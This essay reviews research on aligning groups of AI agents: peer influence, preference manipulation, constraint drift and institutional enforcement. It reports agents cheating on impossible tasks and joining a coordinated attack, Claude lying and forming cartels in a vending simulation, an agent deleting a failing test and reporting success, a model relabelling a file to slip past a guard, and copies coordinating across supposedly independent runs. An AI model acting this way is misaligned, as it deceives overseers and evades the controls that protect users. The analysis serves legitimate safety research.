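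The reports show that agents took suggestions and orders from one another, but not that the group made agents misbehave that would otherwise have behaved well. An internal research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards carried out most of the attack. According to OpenAI, a training run that contributed to this model had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that nobody outside the company knew how much alignment training the agents had received.

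The message board also attracted agents that were already misbehaving. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, those that found the board had usually been stuck on an impossible task and looking for a way to cheat. The board may have given them an excuse to do what they were already inclined to do.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 also doesn't measure the proportion of agents that gave in to peer pressure. The agents started and finished at different times, and METR found that the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part in the attack. Some may have joined because technical information on the board made the attack look useful, which could have persuaded even an agent that didn't care what its peers were doing. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving identical agents the same information and varying only the number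 of peers that seemed to have joined.

The counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The messages and recorded reasoning are still good evidence that agents can acquire goals from one another outside a laboratory game, though they are much weaker evidence about what aligned agents would do.

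### Training agents to resist a group

A defender of individual alignment could reply that developers can train an agent to resist bad influence from other agents. People expect an honest employee to stay honest in a corrupt office, and on this view an agent that gives in to its peers needs more training.

The factory model supports this reply. If training raised h from 0.8 to just over 1.30, a lone agent would report about 93% of the time instead of 83%, and the silent state would disappear. Reducing J from 3 to 2.3 would also remove it. Not every agent needs to be resistant, either. An attacker would have to add 34 agents that always stayed silent to push a group of 50 from reporting into silence. The group's owner would need to add only six that always reported to bring it back, because the other agents already lean towards reporting. De Marzo and colleagues' renewable energy example is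 consistent with this, since a strong enough leaning survived a very large hostile majority.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude for this kind of resistance. Claude should treat the agents it works with much like colleagues, extending reasonable good faith while staying on guard and raising disagreements. It should treat instructions from an agent with no authority over it as information, not orders. If an agent without the authority to approve an action passes on an approval, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved it. Claude should also be sceptical of appeals to urgency. If the agents around it, including its own copies, drift towards something harmful, it should refuse to go along and tell a human where it can. This guidance applies directly to the agent that received the "GO" message.

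None of these experiments shows whether the guidance works. De Marzo and colleagues didn't test any Claude models, and the one Ashery and colleagues used was released in 2024. Teams of several Claude models released after the constitution still caught far fewer sepsis cases than a single agent did. The Cooperative AI Foundation also reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be independent. These cases suggest that the guidance is not enough by itself, but the models might have behaved worse without it.

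Mythos 5's high rate of truces on the shared server suggests the opposite, though the model differed from earlier ones in much more than its guidance on other agents. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one without the constitution's passages about other agents, and place both among peers that behave badly. Researchers would also need to check whether the copies still listened to peers that were right.

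There is some indirect evidence that resistance can be taught. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to limit for now. But the foundation adds that this result may only show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread through a real group.

Training can also make agents easier to lead. OpenAI thinks its agents began contacting one another because they had been trained to work in teams. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the company also believes that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer to others. Developers have good commercial reasons to do more of this training, because agents that cooperate well can take on larger jobs.

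Training an agent to resist hostile agents can also have side effects. Anthropic gave Claude this training, along with separate training in running a business. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the two kinds of training, and it disappeared in Opus 4.8, which had neither. Because Anthropic removed both together, the result doesn't show how much the resistance training contributed.

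A general reduction in J would also make agents less likely to listen to a peer that is right.

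## The objection that alignment is treated as a fixed property

Developers usually test an agent before release, but people then use it for months or years. Critics object that passing a test once can't show that the agent will stay aligned. This objection combines three claims that need different responses.

Suppose a family has an agent that orders its groceries. The agent's target changes if the daughter becomes vegetarian in March, and the orders that suited the family in February no longer do. The agent itself changes if the family's wishes stay the same but it shortens its notes to save space and drops the line about the son's nut allergy. The setting changes if the family's wishes and the agent stay the same, but every household in town gets a similar agent and they all order at 6 a.m., when the discounts start. The shop's website then crashes every morning, although each agent does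 exactly what it did in testing.

| What changed | How someone could notice | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The family's wishes | Ask the family again | Update the agent's instructions |
| The agent | Repeat the original tests on the agent in use | Restore the lost note |
| The setting | Look at all the households' orders together | Change when the shop offers discounts |

The first two repairs consist of aligning individual agents again. Only the crash shows that aligning each agent might not be enough, however often developers do it.

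### Aid after an earthquake

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment among many agents is "a dynamic and social process". The paper distinguishes three kinds of alignment. Objective alignment means the agents' goals fit together well enough to complete a task. Human value alignment means respecting basic values, such as protecting life. Preferential alignment means fitting a particular user's wishes, including how that user understands those values.

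In their example, agents for a humanitarian charity, two national governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive. But the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down and fulfil its contracts.

The agents could complete the task and still serve the victims poorly. Suppose they have 1,000 doses of a medicine, and one country needs 800 while the other needs 200. If the governments' agents split the doses evenly, every truck arrives, but 300 people in the first country go without while 300 doses sit unused in the second.

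Nothing in this example has to change over time. The governments would disagree about the doses even if everyone's preferences stayed fixed, just as raters disagree about a chatbot's answers. The example therefore supports the word "social" better than "dynamic".

Carichon and colleagues propose a standard called holistic alignment. An agent meets it if its objectives fit those of the other agents, it doesn't compromise the balance and variety of users' preferences and values, and it ensures "humanity's well-being". No single agent can guarantee all of this. The charity's agent might negotiate perfectly and still fail because a government closes its airspace. The definition would then count the agent as misaligned, although repairing it wouldn't improve the result. Carichon and colleagues accept that an ideal solution may not exist, and suggest looking for outcomes that nobody could improve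 for one party without hurting another. Many outcomes can meet that condition, including some that favour the most powerful party.

Carichon and colleagues base much of their case on research into human groups, where people defer to confident leaders, discussion can make groups more extreme, and large gaps between winners and losers encourage sabotage. They expect similar problems among AI agents, including a dominant class of agents that suppresses the others. In an appendix, they warn that these patterns may not carry over to AI and ask readers to treat them as hypotheses.

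Later evidence supports some of the hypotheses fairly well. Language models conform to majorities, and diffusion of responsibility is consistent with the results of one of the two software tasks that researchers gave to teams of Claude agents. The prediction of a ruling class remains speculative.

The analogy fails at one important point, because misalignment can emerge from interactions between identical agents. Carichon and colleagues write that individuals must differ in personality, values or mental capacity for this to happen, but identical relief agents can all go to the same flooded town, and groups of identical language models can get stuck on an opinion that their members lean against. Human groups never consist of exact copies, so research on them gives little warning of such failures.

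### When an agent changes what its user wants

The best-developed argument about changing targets concerns preferences that the AI alters. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should follow. The problem gets worse if the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She may end up content with the assistant, even though its influence would have horrified her at the start.

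Carroll and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new situation. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and the reward for an action depends on the θ used to judge it. The instruction "maximise the user's reward" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which θ to use.

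Suppose a streaming service can show a user one of two kinds of programme in each of ten periods. Option X is worth 1 to the user each time. Option Y is worth 0.5 at first, but watching it changes the user, who values it at 2 from then on.

| Preferences used to judge | X in all ten periods | Y in all ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| The original ones throughout | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Those held at each moment | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5 |
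| Those held at the end | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

Y is half as good as X by the user's original preferences, but nearly twice as good by the preferences the user holds at each moment. A system that maximised the second total would be following its objective, and it would change the user on purpose, in the sense that the change is what makes Y worthwhile.

We can't tell from the numbers whether this is manipulation. If Y is a series of conspiracy videos, most people would judge the outcome by the original preferences. But Y could also be a piano course that is dull at first and enjoyable later, and the lessons would always count as a mistake by the original preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

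Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps in this case. Over n periods Y is worth 0.5 + 2(n − 1), which is more than X's total of n once n reaches 2, but a system that considered only the next period would choose X. However, short-sighted systems also favour clickbait. A misleading headline brings a click today and loses the user's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that loss into account.

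Holding an assistant to a person's original preferences doesn't prevent it from influencing them either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original preferences.

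Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the preferences. Each one either rewards influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing. One of the cautious rules allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the user might come to hold. If the user would watch X without the system's help, this rule forbids Y, because the original preferences give Y a 5 and X a 10. The rule would therefore block both the conspiracy videos and the piano course.

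Developers already choose among these options when they pick a training method, though usually not deliberately. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise users' preferences at each moment. RLHF is closer to using people's preferences at the end, since raters judge a response after reading it, and a model can earn higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues describe these matches as approximate. Their examples prove that each rule can fail, but do not measure how often real systems change their users in this way.

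The effect can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose a rival service keeps offering X to respect what the user originally wanted. Once another service has shown the user Y, X is worth 1 to the user and Y is worth 2, so the rival loses the customer without having changed anything. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the general phenomenon "performative target shift", meaning that AI systems alter the values by which people will judge them. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually accept more independent action from them. Carroll and colleagues think their model could cover a society's changing preferences as well as one person's, but leave that to later work.

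### Constraints that fade during a long task

An agent's behaviour can change without retraining. A language model's output depends on the text it is given, which may include instructions, notes, messages and earlier results. During a long task, agents summarise this text and pass parts of the work to one another, and they can leave out a safety rule when they do.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. In one of their examples, a team of coding agents may delete files only in the folder that handles logins. A summary turns this rule into "clean up irrelevant files", and the next agent deletes something outside the folder. That agent followed the instruction it received. Li and colleagues describe four other forms of drift:

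- Permission to read a file becomes permission to edit it.
- A secret key travels through an internal message.
- A log records a deletion without showing who authorised it.
- An agent deletes a failing test and then reports that the job succeeded.

Small losses can add up. If each handover between agents has a 1% chance of losing a rule, the rule survives n handovers with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten handovers and 37% after 100. A test with ten handovers would therefore overstate the rule's chance of surviving a job with 100. Real losses probably don't occur at a constant rate, but the problem remains whenever agents work for longer than their tests last.

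Li and colleagues looked for leaks of private information in AgentLeak, a set of 4,979 records of agents working in healthcare, finance, law and business. They then calculated what two kinds of filter would have caught.

| Records with a leak | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Filter on the final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
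| Filter on all three | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the leaks. However, these figures don't show drift, because they compare different channels rather than different times. The agents may never have applied the privacy rule to their internal messages. Li and colleagues also filtered finished records, so they couldn't see how the agents would have coped without the information the filter removed.

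*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) deals with the passage of time more directly. It isolates cases in which an agent completes its task while an earlier safety constraint still applies but no longer governs what the agent does. The proposed remedy, STAR-Guard, stores such constraints and, when a task resumes, puts the relevant ones back into the agent's context.

Li and colleagues propose keeping the current rules and permissions in a separate program rather than relying on the agent's memory. An agent would need the program's approval before any critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside the company. The program would block a forbidden deletion regardless of what the agents' summaries contained.

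A check can do more than a reminder. If a reminder restores the lost rule after every ten handovers, the chance that the rule is missing at any given moment never exceeds about 10%, compared with 63% after 100 handovers without reminders. But the chance that the rule goes missing at some point during those 100 handovers is still 63%, and an agent could delete the wrong file during any such gap.

A program can check only rules that someone has written down precisely. Li and colleagues concede that an instruction like "be careful with this data" may have to go to a human reviewer. Checks can also be too strict. One of their filters leaked nothing but removed everything the final answer was allowed to contain. A better-tuned filter kept all the permitted content but exposed forbidden information in 1.7% of the test records.

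A defender of individual testing could say that the model never changed. It always tended to lose rules during long jobs, but short tests failed to reveal this. Steel that rusts in seawater likewise has that property even in a dry warehouse. This seems right, and it means alignment can be a lasting property of an agent even if the agent's behaviour varies. The property would describe how the agent responds to long tasks, changed instructions or misbehaving peers. But testers can measure it only under the conditions they think to try, and their results may no longer hold if a company later replaces the agent's memory software.

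### The same behaviour with different results

Großmann's example of a changing setting is software that decides where to send police patrols. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records happen to start at 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where officers record five more. After ten days, the totals are 61 and 10. Every record is accurate and the software has followed the same rule throughout, but its decisions have created the difference in recorded crime that seems to justify them.

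In real systems the records are often misleading from the start. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that arrest data measure what the police do better than they measure crime. In that case a developer could improve the software by giving it a better target, but that alone wouldn't break the loop in the two districts, because the software would still learn only about crimes in the places it sent the patrol.

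The effect of an action can also depend on how many agents take it. Many public bodies rely on the effort of writing to limit how many comments they receive. Suppose a council can read 300 comments a month on a planning proposal, and 200 residents usually write. An agent that helps one more resident to comment does some good. If 5,000 residents use such agents to comment, most comments go unread, including those from people with the most at stake. Each agent has served its user honestly, and training it to write better comments would not give the council more time.

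Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", so developers would have to establish it again for each larger group. His evidence includes the experiment in which teams of Claude agents behaved less ethically than single agents, but he acknowledges that none of the studies he cites showed that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The comments would overwhelm the council, however, even if every agent were perfectly aligned.

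### Alignment as a process

Some researchers respond by redefining alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) define it in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that puts values into practice while balancing the demands of different groups. Großmann endorses this definition.

McKinlay and colleagues describe change on three timescales. The context can change from one decision to the next. More slowly, a system's users change, or come to want different things, as when someone who used social media for entertainment decides to protect their mental health instead. Over decades or centuries, a society can change its mind. People once thought a duel was the proper response to an insult, and many countries now treat dueling as a crime.

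McKinlay and colleagues describe a process in which people first identify the relevant values and build them into a system, then keep checking for misalignment and correcting it. They call the second stage calibration and say that without it, aligned systems will inevitably become misaligned. Their account comes from a review of 172 papers, so it summarises how researchers think about alignment and doesn't measure how quickly systems go wrong. One person coded all the papers, and the search ended in November 2023, before most of the research on groups of language-model agents. They leave open how often developers should ask people about their values, since frequent questions take up time and intrude on privacy.

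An alignment process can also go badly. A company might consult its users every month and still build a system that doesn't reflect their views. To detect this, someone has to compare the system with what the users said, which means asking whether it was aligned at a particular time.

LaCroix makes that question more specific by asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. He starts from the economic theory of delegation and identifies three "axes" along which alignment can fail. The system's objective may not capture what people want, people may lack the information to check on it, or the people concerned may want different things. His "principals" include everyone a system affects, as well as those it acts for. By that standard, the grocery agents are well aligned for the families but badly aligned for the shop.

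Progress on one axis can undo progress on another. For example, if a developer consults more groups, an objective that suits them all becomes harder to write. LaCroix therefore calls alignment a "dynamic equilibrium", meaning a balance that people have to keep restoring, not a game-theoretic equilibrium. He expects the balance to become harder to maintain as systems become more general and affect a wider range of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has one precise goal and few people have a direct stake in it.

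LaCroix also argues that for complex goals, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle, because anyone with an accurate measure could have used it to write a better objective. This goes too far, because it's often easier to recognise a failure than to specify success. School inspectors, for example, can tell that a school is failing its pupils without having a formula for a good education. Some measures, such as interviews with users a year later, may also be accurate but too slow to train on. Such measures are incomplete, but a developer can learn from them that something has gone wrong.

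Großmann makes the boldest of these arguments, claiming that alignment is not solvable. He relies partly on results in computer science showing that no general procedure can determine, for every possible system, whether it will meet a given requirement in every situation. He accepts that these results describe the worst case and that alignment may still succeed for narrow systems and goals. Engineers can verify some ordinary programs even though similar limits apply to them. The results therefore rule out a universal test for alignment, but not useful evidence about a particular agent.

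His point about scale is more practical. An agent that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a failure does, which could range from a bad recipe to a fatal dose.

### Fixed tests for changing systems

Developers can fairly reply that they don't treat alignment as finished. They retrain models, monitor them in use and revise the documents that describe how the models should behave. Anthropic, for instance, has replaced its 2023 constitution with a very different one. This maintenance is the right response when a family's wishes change or an agent loses a rule.

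However, retraining can make things worse when the agent has influenced the user. After ten periods of Y, the user tells the developer that Y is worth 2. If X is still worth 1, a model trained on these new answers will assign a value of 20 to another ten periods of Y and only 10 to ten periods of X. Even a rule based on the preferences people had at the time of training now favours Y. Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may therefore fail to undo such a change. A developer who kept the user's earlier answers could at least notice the change and ask whether the user is glad of it, though the user's reply may also reflect the agent's influence.

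Alignment can be treated as dynamic only up to a point, because testing requires a fixed standard. If testers could revise the standard after seeing the results, any agent could pass. Großmann agrees that the standard has to be fixed in advance, and gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its action would have fitted the intentions of the system's makers and everything they knew. If transformers later caused great harm, a definition that counted all later outcomes would make the system misaligned in hindsight, and nobody could say when the verdict became final. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

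Holistic alignment requires that an agent ensure humanity's well-being, but no test at the time of release could show that it will. Holistic alignment also can't help predict what agents that have passed their tests will do together, because an agent counts as aligned only when the outcome is good.

A standard can be fixed during each test but change between tests. Building inspectors use a dated code, which governments revise after a serious fire. A developer could test an agent against a dated specification, say how long the result holds, and name the events that require a new test, such as a different memory system or a tenfold increase in users. LaCroix discusses a related proposal, that people agree on a fair procedure for choosing an AI system's principles even if they disagree about the principles. They could repeat the procedure as their values change. He replies that the resulting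 objectives may still be imperfect and the system's behaviour hard to check. He adds that powerful groups will have more influence over any real procedure.

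## Rules and institutions for groups of agents

If grocery agents crash a shop's website every morning by rushing to its discounts at once, the shop can spread the discounts over the day instead of changing anyone's agent. Some researchers want to govern the settings where AI agents meet in a similar way, by changing the rules the agents face as well as the agents themselves. When changing the rules isn't enough, they also need monitoring and enforcement, which together with the rules make up an institution.

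### Contracts with gaps

One argument for institutions comes from law and economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with an employment contract. Both are meant to get an agent, whether an AI system or an employee, to serve the interests of the developer or employer, but neither can specify the right action for every case. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which summarises their argument, describes the ideal as a "complete contingent contract", which would cover every situation. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, so such a contract would be impossibly long even for a simple job.

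A courier whom a restaurant pays £5 per delivery won't ride through a crowded playground to save two minutes, even if the contract doesn't mention playgrounds. The law forbids it, bystanders would be furious, and the restaurant would take their side. These outside norms and penalties fill the gap in the contract. An AI agent that learned only from the £5 payment would lack the norms to fill that gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it, as people do.

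Language models have since made part of this easier, because nobody has to write down for them that couriers shouldn't ride through playgrounds. But a human courier also expects consequences for breaking that norm, and a model doesn't face consequences just because it has learned the norm.

In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield argues that most alignment research starts from the wrong picture of how people come to behave well. Societies classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, through formal and informal processes, rather than giving everyone the same preferences or acting on the average of them. People then fit their behaviour to the classification. For example, someone in a queue may badly want to be first and still wait, and people who want different things can still agree about queueing.

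Hadfield suggests building agents that can work out which conduct a community accepts, training models to justify their behaviour in ways that stand up in debate, and having juries of people judge what models do. But a community may accept bad conduct, such as routine bribery, and an agent that knows a norm may still gain by breaking it. Training on debate could reward clever excuses, and a jury can judge only the cases that reach it.

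### States, sanctions and repair

In 2026, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues proposed *Institutional AI*, a framework to deal with that last problem. It borrows a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which a norm states who must do what and when, and a rule adds an "or else". For example, "Firms must choose their output independently" is a norm, and it becomes a rule if firms that break it will be fined. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts give agents only norms, which agents may override under pressure.

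In their notation, an institution changes each agent's payoff from u to u − S, where S is the sanction for what the agent did. As with the labs' fine for padding, following the rule becomes an equilibrium if S is larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking it. A monitor won't catch every violation, so the companion paper that tests the framework uses the condition

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. The two sellers in the earlier example each gained 2 per round by colluding. If a monitor caught them half the time, a penalty of 4 would be enough. If it caught them one time in ten, the penalty would have to be 20. The condition is too lenient when evidence takes time to build up. Sellers who can collude for five rounds before the monitor acts gain 10, so a one-in-ten chance of a sanction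 calls for a penalty of 100.

The framework puts the rules in a public file called a manifest, which lists every standing an agent can have and every permitted move between them. The companion paper's market used these:

| Standing | What happens to the firm | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing | |
| Warning | It receives a public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | It loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and at least $200 | It behaves well for several rounds, or spends credits earned by good conduct |
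| Suspended | It produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A program called the Oracle checks public data for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds and no language model, and opens a case when it finds them. A second program, the Controller, then changes the firm's standing, but only if the manifest allows it. The Controller records the reason in a log that nobody can edit, and the firm reads about its standing before making its next decision. The recovery routes give a firm that has broken the rules a reason to stop, since it would gain little from reforming if the penalties continued anyway.

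The monitor judges agents' conduct and ignores their intent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) supports this choice, on the grounds that even full access to an agent's internal states wouldn't reliably reveal its intent.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to check than agents, because a group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, while the designer has to verify the rules only once. This understates the work, because whether a fine is large enough depends on what agents can gain by breaking the rule, and that may change when more agents join or when they find a way to communicate. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their approach moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions, where the number of possible designs is enormous.

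Institutions can also work without fines. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose mediation for agents whose loyalty to their own stakeholders leads to a bad equilibrium. Suppose each of the two labs that share a cluster can let a mediator book for it. The mediator is a program that requests honestly if both labs use it and pads the request if only one does. If the other lab uses the mediator, a lab gets 3 by using it too and 1 by booking directly and padding. If the other lab doesn't use it, a lab does as well with the mediator as it would by padding. Both labs can therefore safely use the mediator, provided they trust whoever runs it.

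### A prohibition and an enforced rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the companion experiment, which built on the 2024 study in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different goods. Two firms each chose how much to make of two products, which economists call Cournot competition. One firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. Each agent's goal was to maximise its firm's long-run profit.

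The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model faced a copy of itself and each of the other two, which made six pairings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran every pairing 15 times under each of three conditions. The first had no governance. In the second, each agent's prompt contained a "constitution" that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the agent's decisions, but there was no penalty for ignoring it. In the third, the Oracle and Controller enforced the rules.

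They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more concentrated and specialised the market was than under competition. With the original study's costs and demand, a competing firm would devote about 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A run counted as severe collusion if either firm devoted more than about 84%, or if other signs of market division were strong enough.

| 90 runs in each condition | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
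|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 40 under the prohibition, a difference small enough to be chance. Enforced rules reduced it to five. They also lowered the average grade in all six pairings, whereas the prohibition lowered it for some models and raised it for others. Grok-4 Fast's grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when it played itself under the prohibition, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

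These results are evidence against relying on written prohibitions in prompts, but they don't show that constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, would fail. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two. Their prohibition was a few paragraphs of text that competed with an instruction to maximise profit.

Unlike firms under the prohibition, firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round with their own standing, the other firm's standing and what the monitor was looking for. The notice advised firms under review to "diversify across commodities". Diversifying lowers the grade, so some of the improvement may have come from the repeated advice rather than the threat of fines. An experimenter could test this by sending the same notices without fining anyone.

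The seller agents behaved more like firms that needed constant supervision than firms deterred by a credible threat. Across the 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs needed no enforcement. The first sanction typically took effect around the fifth round.

It's also unclear how much the divided markets would have hurt buyers. In the 2024 study, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and five of the other. If both did this, each product would sell for $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33. The profits in the newer experiment are another reason for doubt. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Competing firms would earn that much in about 28 rounds, so if the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original study, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than they would have by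 competing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an enforced rule can change how agents divide a market, but weaker evidence that the rule protected buyers.

### A written rule that worked

An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) had almost the opposite result. It kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the rules around them. An agent working for one organisation held a confidential file and needed a specialist to complete a task. Using an outside specialist earned 10 points, but sending the file outside required approval, which reduced the payoff to 9. The payoff for doing the job internally varied from 10 down to 2.

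With no rule, the agents improperly sent the file out 20.8% of the time when the internal route was worth 2, and never when it was worth 10. Each of the six arrangements was tested on the same 384 cases, with four models.

| Arrangement | Improper transfers | Tasks completed properly |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
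| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

The guards are programs that can block an action. The weaker one failed because an agent could relabel the file, which made the transfer look permitted although the original restriction still applied. All 22 of its failures happened this way, 18 of them with DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, without being told to look for a loophole, the model identified that the current label blocked the profitable route, changed the label and sent the file. In a smaller test of difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past this guard 25% of the time.

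No improper transfers went through with either the detailed rule or the stronger guard. With the detailed rule, no agent attempted one. With the stronger guard, agents attempted one in 51 cases, and in 44 of these they completed the task properly after the guard stopped them. A company that replaced its model might lose the protection of the detailed rule, because a rule in the prompt depends on the model following it, but the guard would remain in place.

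Several differences could explain why a written rule worked here and failed in the market. The detailed rule described the relabelling trick and specified that relabelling didn't remove the restriction. It also included an alternative that was nearly as profitable. Sending a file is a single act that an agent can recognise as forbidden, while dividing a market happens gradually and depends on what the other firm does. Abdullah X's main test also involved only one decision-maker, since the specialists didn't make choices of their own. The test shows how rules affect one agent's handling of other people's information, but provides little evidence about how groups behave.

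With no violations in 384 cases, the true violation rate could be as high as about 1%. The tasks were also simplified, and most of the models were small. Still, the two experiments together give reason to doubt that either prompts or enforcement is better in general. The results depended on the details of each rule and on what the enforcing program treated as proof of permission.

### Shared resources and separate roles

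In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents that share resources need institutions, because aligning each agent individually does not produce a cooperative society. They describe open-source code, public databases and computing power as "artificial commons" that agents can exhaust, much as fishing boats can use up the fish in a lake. They are collecting the sanctions, norms and other mechanisms that people have used to manage commons. The paper is a research agenda and includes no measurements of which mechanisms work for AI.

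Abdullah X tested a small commons in which four agents each requested part of 100 units of computing power. A program limited every request to 30 units, and the agents could see this limit in only some runs. In 256 decisions, agents that needed less than 30 units and served only their own principals never requested exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, but did so seven times when it was visible. When the agents' goal was the welfare of the whole group, the number of such requests rose from two with the limit hidden to 16 with it visible. Telling agents to request only what they needed brought both figures to zero. The effects are small, but they show that publishing a limit can encourage some agents to treat it as a target.

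Other institutions divide up what each member can see and approve. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a team of agents that writes documents. A Composer drafts the text, and a Corroborator compares its claims with the sources. A Critic then judges whether the draft makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the sources. The Critic can't look at them even if another agent asks it to, because its software has no function for retrieving them. Human peer reviewers, by contrast, have to be trusted not to look up who wrote an anonymous paper.

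Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 writing projects, and the successful ones took an average of 4.3 rounds of drafting and checking. The Corroborator classed 52% of drafts as containing fabrication. In one project, the system was supposed to write a literature review, but the sources were raw search transcripts that couldn't support one. Over five drafts, the system moved from inventing material to refusing the task and proposing alternatives.

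These observations are encouraging, but the system was not compared with a single agent or with a team whose members could see everything. Quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and acceptance, but a rise was almost guaranteed because the Critic awards the scores and accepts only drafts that score highly enough. The 52% figure also comes from one agent judging another, and both ran on the same family of Claude models, so the checker may be prone to the same errors as the writer. The system also drafted the paper about itself, as Waites explains at the start.

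Separate reviewers did little to help the teams of Claude agents that built the sepsis and news programs. Those reviewers had to notice a danger that nobody had asked them to look for. The Corroborator has an easier job, because it can compare each claim with a source.

### Who writes the rules and who gets around them

If the two sellers could write the rules for their own market, they might ban discounts. Their customers would write different rules, and choosing between them means deciding whose interests count. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems can eventually design and run the institutions themselves. Any procedure for giving people that say has the same problems as voting on a chatbot's values.

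In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) agrees that people must keep authority over collective goals and acceptable risks, and adds that those in authority must answer to the people affected. He wants researchers to place matched groups of agents under different rules and compare the results. He notes that such experiments can show whether agents stick to their objectives, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

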